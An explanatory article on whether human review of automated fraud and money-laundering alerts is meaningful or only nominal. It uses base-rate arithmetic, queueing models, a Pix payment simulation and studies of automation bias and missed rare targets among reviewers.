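# Meaningful and nominal human oversight: review capacity in automated fraud and financial-crime monitoring

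## What human review of automated alerts is meant to do

Banks, welfare agencies, online platforms and many other organisations use automated systems to monitor more activity than their staff could read. When a system finds a case that looks wrong, it raises an alert, which flags the case for a person to assess. People review these alerts because the systems make mistakes, and because the decisions that follow, such as freezing an account or reporting a customer to the authorities, can do real damage. Legislators also rely on human review. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

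Human review works only if reviewers have time to assess the alerts. When there are more alerts than they can assess, the procedure can stay in place even though the checking has stopped. Supervisors have documented this problem most fully in bank monitoring for fraud and money laundering. A single bank alert illustrates the process.

### From transaction to report

Suppose a customer of a US bank, whose account normally shows a salary and household bills, deposits $3,000 in cash ten times over 15 days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid that report often split a large sum into smaller deposits. The customer may be laundering drug money, or may have started a weekend food stall.

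The bank's software can pick up the deposits with a rule, a fixed test written in advance. US bank regulators set common examination standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), whose *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* includes nearly this rule as an example (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering). Other systems use a model that scores the account by comparing it with its own history or with similar customers. In both designs, someone has to choose the threshold at which the system raises an alert. A filter that reacts only to more than $10,000 of cash in a day would miss all ten deposits, while a very low threshold would flag many of the city's food stalls.

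The alert then joins the backlog of alerts that nobody has reviewed yet. Review capacity is the reviewer time available in a period for assessing alerts at the depth the task requires. Coverage is the share of alerts that reviewers can assess at that depth in that time. If a team has 400 hours a week and each alert takes half an hour, it can assess 800 alerts. If 2,000 arrive that week, coverage is 40%. A bank can keep the backlog down with an alert cap, a fixed limit on how many alerts the system may generate in a period.

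When a reviewer reaches the alert, they look at the account history and the bank's record of who the customer is and what activity to expect. They may search the internet, and may also want to ask the customer where the cash came from. Asking is delicate because US law forbids a bank to reveal that it has reported someone. Regulators eased this difficulty in September 2026 by clarifying that banks may discuss the facts with a customer as long as they do not disclose that a report exists (Sanneh, 2026, *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs*).

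The reviewer usually either closes the alert or escalates it, a decision called the disposition. An escalated alert becomes a case, and an authorised person or committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a financial firm must send to the authorities when it suspects crime. Under the rules that the FFIEC summarises, a bank can meet the threshold for filing without having to prove a crime, if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more may involve money laundering or other illegal activity. Law enforcement is responsible for investigating the crime.

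A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, starting when a review finds the activity suspicious rather than when the software raises the alert. The FFIEC has a sensible reason for this, since an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house can trigger the same alerts as a crime. But it also means an alert can wait in a long queue without the bank missing its filing deadline. For the review itself, the bank is held only to a looser expectation that it finish in a "reasonable period of time".

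The early stages of this chain are also the hardest to see from outside. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives SARs, estimated in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) that it takes 20 minutes to consider whether a new case merits a report and 25 minutes to document a decision against one. Drawing on a survey of 13 banks in which 42% of cases led to a SAR, the bureau inferred that firms had reviewed about 5.6 million cases to produce the 2.3 million original reports of 2019. It gave no figure for the stage before that, in which a reviewer decides whether an alert is real, because it lacked the data. According to JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, FinCEN clarified in October 2025 that US rules do not require a firm to document a decision against filing.

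### Fraud alerts and money-laundering alerts

Fraud monitoring follows similar steps, but reviewers have seconds or hours to act. Typically, a criminal has tricked a customer into sending money, and the bank may still be able to stop the payment. UK rules in force since 30 October 2024 let firms hold an outgoing payment for longer, up to four business days, when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains the rules in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* and describes the aim as preventing fraud while minimising the impact on legitimate payments.

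The payment rules agreed by EU negotiators rely heavily on automatic controls, including real-time monitoring of instant transfers. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* notes that a firm's failure to monitor will affect whether customers get refunds. The receiving firm will also have to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. With an instant transfer, software almost has to make the first decision, and a person can do little more than review the freeze afterwards.

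Money-laundering monitoring usually starts once the money has moved. The *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines transaction monitoring as monitoring transactions "after their execution". The reviewer works over days or weeks and produces a report. A delay in reviewing a fraud alert lets the payment go through or keeps an honest customer waiting for it, but a delay in money-laundering review leaves the police uninformed while the account stays in use.

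### Two ways to fail

An alert on a harmless case is a false positive. If the reviewer does not recognise it as one, the bank may block the food-stall owner's payments or close the account. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a wrongly flagged bank payment in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It describes the consequences as customer dissatisfaction and disruption, but they could be more serious if the payment was the month's rent.

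The opposite error occurs when the deposits are drug money and the reviewer closes the alert as harmless. The bank may never learn of this mistake, because a blocked customer will complain but a launderer has good reason to stay silent.

Three measures help distinguish these failures. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are truly criminal or erroneous. Precision is the share of alerts that flag true cases. The detection rate is the share of true cases caught, and it can be measured for the system or for the reviewer. Because crime is rare among ordinary transactions, a system can have a high detection rate and still send its reviewers mostly false positives.

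Escalating every alert shifts the unread pile to the authorities who receive the reports, even if it seems to guard against wrongly closing an alert. The Wolfsberg Group complains of "defensive" reports, which banks file to protect themselves from their regulators, and cites German figures from 2022. Of 337,186 reports, the national financial intelligence unit forwarded 15.3% to law enforcement, and feedback showed that 95% of the resulting cases closed without prosecution. The Group's members pay for this reporting and have an interest in doing less of it, and a case that closed without prosecution may still have given the police something useful. Even so, the figures make it hard to assume that escalation has no downside.

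### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation often loosely describe a person as being "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts a computer that acts only after human approval just one level below a computer that acts unless a human vetoes it in time, but Baum and Laux consider the two different in kind.

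Both roles occur in a bank. If a person must approve every SAR before it is filed, that person is in the loop for the decision to report. If the software freezes a payment by itself and a reviewer can release it, the reviewer is on the loop for the freeze. A manager who reviews last month's closed alerts and adjusts the system is also on the loop, in what Baum and Laux call the asynchronous mode, because the correction affects only future decisions. The bank or its software supplier may exercise an anticipatory form of control by setting limits on the system beforehand, such as a threshold, and revising them in light of results. Under the AI Act, the supplier of an AI system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

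The effect of having too few staff to review every alert also depends on whether the reviewer is a gate or a switch. Suspicious deposits go unreported if the reviewer is a gate and nobody reaches the alert, while if the reviewer is a switch, the default stands and an honest customer's money stays frozen.

More debatably, Baum and Laux also reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, and only for people whom the organisation has prepared and placed to monitor the system and substantially reduce its risks. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but does not oversee the system. On this view, an analyst who works through the money-laundering queue is part of the monitoring process, and somebody else has to check whether the process works. Yet an analyst who closes a false alert has corrected the software's mistake, which most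 people would call oversight. Baum and Laux allow that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the process and that one person can hold both roles, though they warn that this invites conflicts of interest. Their practical advice applies under either definition. Where the front-line reviewer cannot be independent, an independent person at another level should look at the overall pattern.

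### Meaningful and nominal review

A person's place in the chain does not determine whether their review makes a difference. The EDPS offers two definitions for judging this, though it does not intend them as legal interpretation. "Meaningful" oversight is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a "procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". "Effective" oversight has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, in particular by preventing or reducing harm. Other writers treat the two words as synonyms, and combining them is convenient for alert review. Meaningful review is then human review that can change the outcome and does so when the system is wrong, while nominal review exists in the procedure but does not affect outcomes in practice.

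In many automated decisions, review is probably nominal if people always agree with the machine. In alert queues, however, closing an alert means disagreeing with the system that raised it, so a reviewer who closes nearly every alert unread will appear highly independent on a count of overrides. A careful reviewer who receives mostly false positives could have the same closure rate, so that rate cannot distinguish the two. Banks can distinguish them with seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers placed among the real alerts to measure whether reviewers catch them.

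### Four conditions, and what volume does to them

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and derive four conditions a reviewer must meet to do the job properly: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The EDPS describes these more plainly as the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency, and intentions that suit the role. Any of the four conditions can fail when a reviewer has too many alerts.

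The reviewer must have the **power to intervene**, which means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A fraud reviewer with full authority to block a payment has something close to a pseudo-option if a backlog keeps them from seeing the alert until the money has gone.

Reviewers need access to enough information to see the risk and what would reduce it. The evidence about the food stall is probably in the customer file or available by phone, but someone with two minutes per alert will see little beyond what the software displays. The EDPS describes content moderators who have to judge flagged posts within seconds. Sterz and colleagues say that preselecting cases helps, because a person with fewer cases can learn more about each. An alert system is a form of preselection, but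 it stops helping once it selects more cases than reviewers can read.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as a person's ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Exhaustion weakens it, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The EDPS puts more emphasis on whether people feel free to override the system. It describes Poland's job centres, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support from 2014 to 2019. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In a bank, the pressure not to override can be subtler. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must justify an override in writing may let the output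 stand. Escalating an alert also means building a case, and that extra work is harder to take on when fifty more alerts are due by evening.

**Fitting intentions.** A reviewer has to want to reduce the risk, and employers can discourage this. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS concludes that these employees had the power and the understanding to intervene and lacked only the right intentions. That is probably too simple, since a volume target reduces time as well as motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and proposes that more satisfying work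 would make suitable intentions more likely. It might, but a pleasant interface seems unlikely to offset the pressure of a daily quota.

These conditions are more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for proving that oversight of a given queue has failed. Sterz and colleagues derived the links between pressures and conditions by reasoning, and they acknowledge that some of those links still need considerable empirical research. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough.

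On their account, moral responsibility consists of the first three conditions together. A reviewer whom the queue has deprived of power, knowledge or self-control is therefore not morally responsible for a missed crime, and attention turns to whoever set the threshold and the staffing. The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion from the study of accidents. When a controller misses a critical alert, it recommends asking, "Why did the system allow an unmanaged alert burden?" In the US, the FFIEC already expects banks themselves to assign adequate staff to alerts, taking into account their risks and transaction volume.

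## Why monitoring systems raise more alerts than reviewers can assess

Reviewers run short of time mostly because criminal payments are so rare. Even an accurate system flags far more harmless transactions than criminal ones, and someone has to review each alert.

### Rare crimes and mostly false alerts

Suppose a bank's customers make 10 million transactions a month and one in 10,000 is criminal. That makes 1,000 criminal transactions and 9,999,000 harmless ones. The bank's software detects 80% of the criminal transactions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it produces 800 true alerts and 49,995 false positives. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is about 1.6%. Reviewers have to open more than 60 false alerts for every true one.

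The same calculation works for any system. Let b be the base rate, d the system's detection rate, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless transactions that the system flags:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When crime is this rare, precision is close to b × d / f, which in the example is 0.0001 × 0.8 / 0.005, or 1.6%. A flagged transaction is almost 160 times as likely to be criminal as an average one, but because only one in 10,000 transactions is criminal, about 98% of alerts are still false.

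Better detection would barely increase the share of alerts that are true. If the software caught every criminal transaction, it would add 200 true alerts and that share would rise to about 2%. The false-positive rate matters far more. The software now flags one in 200 harmless transactions, and for half the alerts to be true, it could flag only one in 12,500.

People in the industry often use "false-positive rate" for a different measure, the share of alerts that are false, which is 98.4% in the example. A software vendor could therefore advertise a rate of 0.5% while the bank's reviewers complained of 98.4%, and both figures would be correct.

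The invented base rate is realistic for payment fraud. In 2025, customers of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, contested about one in 3,300 transactions, and institutions accepted the complaint for about one in 18,000 of all transactions. These figures come from central bank data that *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) uses to build a simulation. Nobody has a comparable count for money laundering. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), a study for the SWIFT Institute that draws on 63 interviews, quotes an investigator on the reason: "launderers don't leave a calling card". A bank therefore rarely knows the base rate of laundering among its customers or the share of laundering its software detects.

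Doubts about this kind of monitoring predate most of the systems. In September 1995, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment completed a study of whether AI could detect money laundering by screening wire transfers (Jensen, 1997). The trade magazine Bank Systems & Technology later quoted the study's conclusion that there were no experts or data to make this feasible "through wire transfer monitoring alone". A division chief at FinCEN compared the task to looking for a needle in a stack of other needles.

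Redhead describes a choice between broad alert criteria, which catch mostly innocent activity, and very detailed criteria, which produce few alerts but probably miss a lot of crime. Broad criteria are usually the safer choice for a bank's compliance department because regulators punish banks for missing crime. Redhead cites an analysis by the advisory firm Duff and Phelps in which 22% of regulatory fines between 2015 and 2020 related to failures in monitoring and reporting.

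Raising an alert also costs much less than reviewing it. A specialist at a monitoring vendor told Redhead that handling typically accounts for more than 90% of an alert's cost. Most of the expense of adding a detection rule therefore comes from reviewing what it flags, and each added rule brings more alerts. The consultancy EY (2018) surveyed banks, mostly about their European operations, and found at least ten types of detection rule each used by more than half of them. Ten rules that each flag one harmless transaction in 2,000, and rarely flag the same one, would together produce the invented bank's 0.5%. EY also found that most systems still create alerts for each account rather than each customer, so one person with three accounts can generate three alerts.

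### Alert figures from real banks

The Bank Policy Institute, an association of large US banks, published one of the few large counts of alerts in its 2018 study *Getting to Effectiveness*. The 19 participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one report for every 25 alerts.

That 4% conversion rate is approximate. As FinCEN has noted, the study counted only money-laundering alerts but included fraud reports among its SARs, which inflates the rate. Several alerts can also lead to a single SAR, which lowers it.

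The share of alerts that lead to a SAR also varies widely between types of banking. In EY's survey, it was 14% in retail banking, 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in markets businesses, which trade securities and similar products. Markets businesses commonly went an entire year without any alert leading to a SAR. Reviewers closed between 69% and 85% of alerts at the first stage of review, depending on the sector, and two-thirds of investigators worked on that stage. The average share of alerts that led to a SAR had barely changed since EY's previous survey in 2014.

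Redhead estimates that roughly 70–95% of alerts are false and that the conversion rate is 2–10%, but warns that the data are hard to collect. The head of monitoring at one European institution, however, reported a conversion rate above 30% and credited frequent retuning of the rules. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) reports false-positive rates above 90% at most banks.

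Trade articles and vendors often repeat a simpler figure, that 95% of alerts are false positives. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* has "over 95%" in its headline and refers to a report by Global Investigations Review, a legal journal. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper published by Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, puts the average at 90–95%. The figure goes back at least to the accounting firm PwC. Furst (2017), in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the website of the monitoring vendor DataVisor, attributes the 90–95% range to a PwC report but doesn't identify a sample of banks or define a false positive.

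The figure is plausible, but it depends on what counts as false. If a false positive is any alert that did not end in a SAR, about 96% of alerts at the 19 US banks were false positives. That definition counts every unreported alert as harmless and every reported alert as a crime. But reviewers make mistakes, and EY's survey has a separate category for alerts that deserved investigation but went no further.

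### Why a filed report is not proof of a crime

A bank needs only suspicion to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The Bank Policy Institute describes SARs as information for law enforcement and "not reflections of guilt". The US law firm Adams & Reese writes in *SAR Quality Over Quantity* that many reports rested largely on cash activity or on conduct that was unusual but lawful. For example, a bank could report ten cash deposits from a new food stall and still have followed the rules.

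The share of SARs that authorities act on does not show how many were correct. Among the banks in the 2018 study that kept records, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs, and McKinsey reports that authorities do not act on 80–90% of them. Police may not follow up because the customer was innocent or because they had other priorities. Counting follow-up requests also misses some uses of SARs, because investigators can search the database of reports without contacting the bank.

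The ABA Banking Journal, the American Bankers Association's magazine, reports FinCEN's finding that more than 87% of the investigations that the US tax agency's criminal arm recommended for prosecution over two years had a related Bank Secrecy Act filing. This is good evidence that the filings are useful, but it doesn't measure the share of filings that lead to an investigation. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, along with 20.5 million routine reports of large cash transactions. With that many filings, most serious investigations could have a related one even if almost no filings led to an investigation.

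The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that objects to the searches on privacy grounds, similarly criticizes FinCEN for advertising effectiveness of more than 90% in a report, when that figure was the share of surveyed law enforcement officials who said they valued the data.

A SAR conversion rate is therefore a poor substitute for precision. The hypothetical bank could file reports on 4% of its alerts, about 2,000 a month, even though only 800 of them are true. More than half of those reports would concern innocent customers.

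### From alerts to hours

If an alert takes 20 minutes to assess properly, the invented bank's 50,800 alerts a month need about 16,900 hours of work. If each analyst has 120 productive hours a month after leave, training and meetings, the bank needs 141 analysts.

The 20 minutes is an assumption, though it matches FinCEN's estimate for the later stage of considering a case. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed 15 large US banks, divided the yearly hours of staff working on SARs by the number of SARs filed, and got 21.41 hours per report. At 25 alerts per report, that comes to about 50 minutes per alert, including the time spent investigating escalated cases and writing reports. The figures for hours and alerts per report come from different surveys in different years, but they suggest that 20 minutes for the review alone is not too high.

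Now suppose the bank has 40 analysts, who together can work 4,800 hours a month. They can either assess 14,400 alerts at full depth, which is 28% of the total, or open every alert and spend less than six minutes on each.

If the analysts review 28% of alerts, chosen at random, they will see about 227 of the 800 true ones. The other 573 stay unread, and the software never flagged the remaining 200 criminal transactions. The system therefore detects 80% of criminal transactions, but the analysts review only 23% of them, and they may misjudge some of those.

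Reviewing the most suspicious alerts first can work better than reviewing alerts at random, but the result depends heavily on how a bank ranks them. In *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?*, Malik (2026) tested two ranking methods on public Bitcoin data, with capacity to review 1% of addresses (roughly the equivalent of accounts). One method scored individual transactions and combined the scores for each address, while the other scored addresses directly from a summary of the same transaction information. The transaction method found 30.2 known illicit addresses per 100 reviews, compared with 4.3 for the address method, and the two lists had few addresses in common. Results also varied between periods, and in two of them more than 91 of every 100 reviews from an address-based queue found illicit activity. About two-thirds of the addresses in the test data had no known status,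 so the true counts could be higher.

If analysts spend six minutes on each alert, they do not have to choose which alerts to review. They see all 800 true alerts, but have less than a third of the time they need to recognise them. The number they would miss depends partly on how people judge a long series of mostly false alerts.

Better software reduces the shortfall without removing it. Vendors and compliance staff told Redhead that applying machine learning and automation to existing alerts can reduce false positives by 40–50%. Suppose the invented bank halves its false-positive rate to 0.25% and loses no detection:

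| | False-positive rate 0.5% | False-positive rate 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 50,800 | 25,800 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Review hours needed | 16,900 | 8,600 |
| Analysts needed | 141 | 72 |
| Coverage with 40 analysts | 28% | 56% |
| Minutes per alert if 40 analysts open all | 5.7 | 11.2 |

The bank still needs 32 more analysts than it has. To reduce its alerts to the number 40 analysts can assess, it would have to cut the false-positive rate by nearly three-quarters, to about 0.14%, and still catch the same crimes.

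Large banks can probably avoid a shortfall of this size if they spend enough on staff to review the alerts they choose to raise. At 20 minutes each, the 16 million alerts in the 2018 study would take about 3,700 full-time analysts, and the 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance. However, the study counted alerts that the banks reviewed after setting their own thresholds, so it doesn't show how many they would have raised if staffing had not mattered.

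### How a queue behaves near full capacity

Monthly totals understate the problem because alerts arrive unevenly. The useful measure is utilisation, the hours of work arriving divided by the reviewer hours available. A team can run short of time well before utilisation reaches 100%.

A reviewer who can handle three alerts an hour is at 90% utilisation when an average of 2.7 arrive each hour, which leaves time for 0.3 more. If a busy day leaves 30 extra alerts in the queue, the reviewer needs about 100 working hours to clear them. At 99% utilisation, clearing the same 30 alerts takes about 1,000 working hours, and another busy day will almost certainly come before then. Quiet periods do not make up for this, because the reviewer cannot use idle time to assess alerts that have not yet arrived.

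The simplest standard model of a queue has one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely. If s is the average review time and u is utilisation, then:

average wait = s × u / (1 − u)

With 20-minute reviews, the average wait is 20 minutes at 50% utilisation and 80 minutes at 80%. It is three hours at 90%, more than six hours at 95%, and 33 hours at 99%. The wait climbs steeply because the formula divides by the spare capacity, 1 − u, which shrinks towards zero as utilisation rises.

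At the same utilisation, alerts wait much less time with a large team sharing one queue than with a small team, because random bursts average out and a reviewer is usually about to finish. The large team's waiting time stays low until utilisation is very close to 100%, then rises more abruptly. Team size helps only with random variation, so if alerts always surge on payday, the surge affects a large team as much as a small one.

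When utilisation is above 100%, the backlog never clears. At the invented bank, utilisation is about 350%. Each month 50,800 alerts arrive and the 40 analysts review 14,400, so the backlog grows by about 36,400. After a year it holds around 437,000 alerts, and if the analysts review them in order, a new alert will wait about two and a half years. Expanding the team to 141 analysts at that point would roughly stop the growth but wouldn't reduce the backlog. With 150 analysts, the bank could clear about 3,200 old alerts a month and would need more than 11 years to finish.

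No bank would let alerts exceed its review capacity for long without responding, so it has to delay reviews, review alerts less thoroughly or suppress some of them. Banks can combine these responses, which look very different in the statistics.

A bank with more alerts than its analysts can assess may delay reviews, make them less thorough or suppress alerts. Delay is the easiest to see because it leaves a backlog that managers and regulators can count. Less thorough reviews can clear that backlog. If analysts at a hypothetical bank spend 5.7 minutes on each alert, they can close all 50,800 generated each month, and a report on the queue would show every alert reviewed on time. The bank could also raise its thresholds or cap alerts until only 14,400 remain each month, then report that analysts reviewed every alert in full. FinCEN has penalised US banks for capping alerts to suit the number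 of staff. A short queue is therefore weak evidence of adequate capacity unless the bank also knows how long each review took and which alerts its settings removed.

### Simulated fraud teams of different sizes

In fraud monitoring, banks can often delay a suspicious payment only for a limited time. A bank in Brazil may hold a suspicious Pix payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 minutes at night. If no reviewer has decided by then, the payment goes through and the bank cannot reverse it. The bank can ask the receiving institution to return whatever is left in the account, but in 2025 this recovered only 9% of the value in accepted complaints.

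PixSim, which Zeimarani and colleagues published in September 2026, simulates this system with different numbers of analysts. Each 30-day run has 1.08 million accounts and about 36 million transactions, with fraud set at the rate of accepted complaints. A model scores each transaction, and a rule then passes it, blocks it or sends it to an analyst. The simulated analysts take the oldest alert first. Zeimarani and colleagues set the alert volume to keep about five analysts fully busy and used a team of six as the normal case.

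The simulations compared several rules. A fixed rule automatically blocks the highest-scoring transactions and sends those above a lower threshold to analysts, however long the queue is. A queue-aware rule blocks nothing automatically and raises its alert threshold as the queue grows. The results below are averages over the same ten simulated worlds for each team size. Lost value is the share of the money in fraudulent transfers that neither the rule nor later recovery saved.

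| Analysts | Fixed rule: alerts that expired | Fixed rule: value lost | Queue-aware rule: alerts that expired | Queue-aware rule: value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 12% | 32% |

With no intervention at all, the simulated victims lost 78% of the value.

Under the fixed rule, losing one analyst out of six raises the share of expired alerts from 2% to 19%, and losing a second raises it to 59%. Four analysts have about 80% of the time the alerts require, so the shortage of hours alone would explain only about 20% of alerts expiring. The rest probably expire because analysts always take the oldest alert first. When the team falls behind, they keep reaching payments with only minutes left, and any review that finishes after the deadline is wasted.

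The queue-aware rule avoids most of this by suppressing alerts. When staff are plentiful, it does worse than the fixed rule, losing 22% of the value with six analysts compared with 13%. With three analysts, the two rules were statistically indistinguishable over 20 simulated worlds. The queue-aware rule seemed to do better with four, but when Zeimarani and colleagues repeated that comparison on ten more worlds, with the test for success fixed in advance, the advantage was too small to confirm. The simulation supports the claim that the best rule depends on review capacity, but it does not identify a team size at which a bank should switch.

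The timing of shifts mattered as much as the number of analysts. With six analysts, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired when their hours were spread evenly around the clock, but only 2% expired when the same hours followed the daily pattern of payments. A bank that compares monthly hours with monthly alerts would see no difference between the two schedules.

Understaffing also reduced the number of legitimate payments wrongly refused. With the full team, the fixed rule and its analysts wrongly refused about 404 in 20 days. With half the team, they wrongly refused about 127, because fewer alerts reached an analyst who could make that mistake. A bank that judged its fraud team by customer complaints might therefore think the team had improved.

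The simulation also shows that a model's headline accuracy score can improve while its alerts get worse. One common score, AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random fraud above a random legitimate transaction. When Zeimarani and colleagues removed data about the receiving account's payment history, the model's AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.99, but the share of its alerts that were fraud under the fixed rule fell from 6.3% to 2.8%. Because fraud is so rare, nearly all of the AUC depends on transactions that no analyst would ever see, while alerts come only from the very top of the ranking.

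How far these results apply to a real bank depends on assumptions that nobody has checked against data. Zeimarani and colleagues found no public source for how long reviews take or how accurate they are. They assumed that reviews take a median of six minutes, and that analysts stop 55% of the social-engineering scams and 85% of the account takeovers they review, while wrongly refusing 3% of legitimate payments. If real reviews took half as long, three analysts could do the work of six. The model includes delay and suppression, but its simulated analysts are equally accurate however busy they are. In a real team under pressure, hurried reviews could make the losses higher.

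Other parts of the model are better supported. It was fitted to the central bank's 2025 data and gives a recovery rate of 9.6%, close to the actual 9.0%. But it underestimated the rate for February to April 2026, after the rules had changed, giving 11.4% when the actual rate was 14.2%. It also applies the same rule at every bank in the country, and its simulated criminal accounts are probably easier to spot than real ones. Zeimarani and colleagues describe the absolute loss figures as optimistic and plan to test other review times and accuracy levels.

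## How reviewers' judgement changes when alerts are many and mostly false

Unlike PixSim's simulated analysts, real reviewers probably judge alerts less well when they are busy. Research on people who check long series of cases suggests that they let software suggestions sway them, miss rare targets, pay less attention to repeated alerts, and cut checks short when they lack time. A crowded alert queue can produce all four effects at once, but they need different remedies and sometimes shift reviewers' decisions in opposite directions.

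Almost all of this evidence comes from outside finance. The strongest experiments involve radiologists reading mammograms and volunteers searching for objects on a screen. Most of the rest comes from clinics, courts and welfare offices. The evidence is a reasonable guide to how people tend to respond, but a poor basis for estimating how many true alerts a particular bank's analysts miss.

### Software suggestions

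*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), reports strong automation bias among 27 radiologists. They read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, and graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for mammogram findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

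| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. However, the radiologists had suggestions for every image, so the results do not show how well they would have graded the same mammograms alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the "AI" was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product.

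A later experiment did include unaided reading. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the July 2026 study, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the median share the readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed they also looked at these images slightly less closely with AI. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

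The tool's false alarms did less damage in that experiment. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they read without AI. Less experienced readers may find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers and 20 brain scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable in both conditions.

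In a bank, automation bias can produce too many reports or too few, depending on what the analyst sees. A bare alert marks a case as suspicious, so an analyst who trusts it too much will escalate harmless cases. But if the software also attaches a risk score, a low score could work like the missing mark on a mammogram and lead the analyst to close a true alert after a glance.

Explaining the software's output does not reliably fix the problem. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations lowered the clinicians' accuracy when accompanied by simple, easily read explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested three popular explanation methods on professional fraud analysts in online retail and found no evidence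 that any of them improved the analysts' performance. Experiments with working fraud analysts are scarce, and this one varied the explanations but not the number of alerts.

### Rare targets

A reviewer sees only the cases that the software flags, so the system's precision determines how often they see a true one. At the invented bank, 1.6% of alerts are true, so an analyst who assesses 20 a day would see a true one about every three days.

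People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Nearly all their errors were misses rather than false alarms.

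Most of the evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because boredom dulls their perception. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no consistent effect on how well people could tell targets from harmless items, but it made them require more evidence before answering that a target was present, a very large shift of 1.8 standard deviations.

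Demanding more evidence is often sensible. If only 1.6% of alerts are true, an analyst needs evidence about 60 times more likely to appear with a crime than without one before a crime is as likely as not. But a bank must report on suspicion, which falls well short of even odds. An analyst whose threshold has drifted from "suspicious" towards "probably criminal" will close alerts that the bank should have reported, even though most of those alerts involve no crime.

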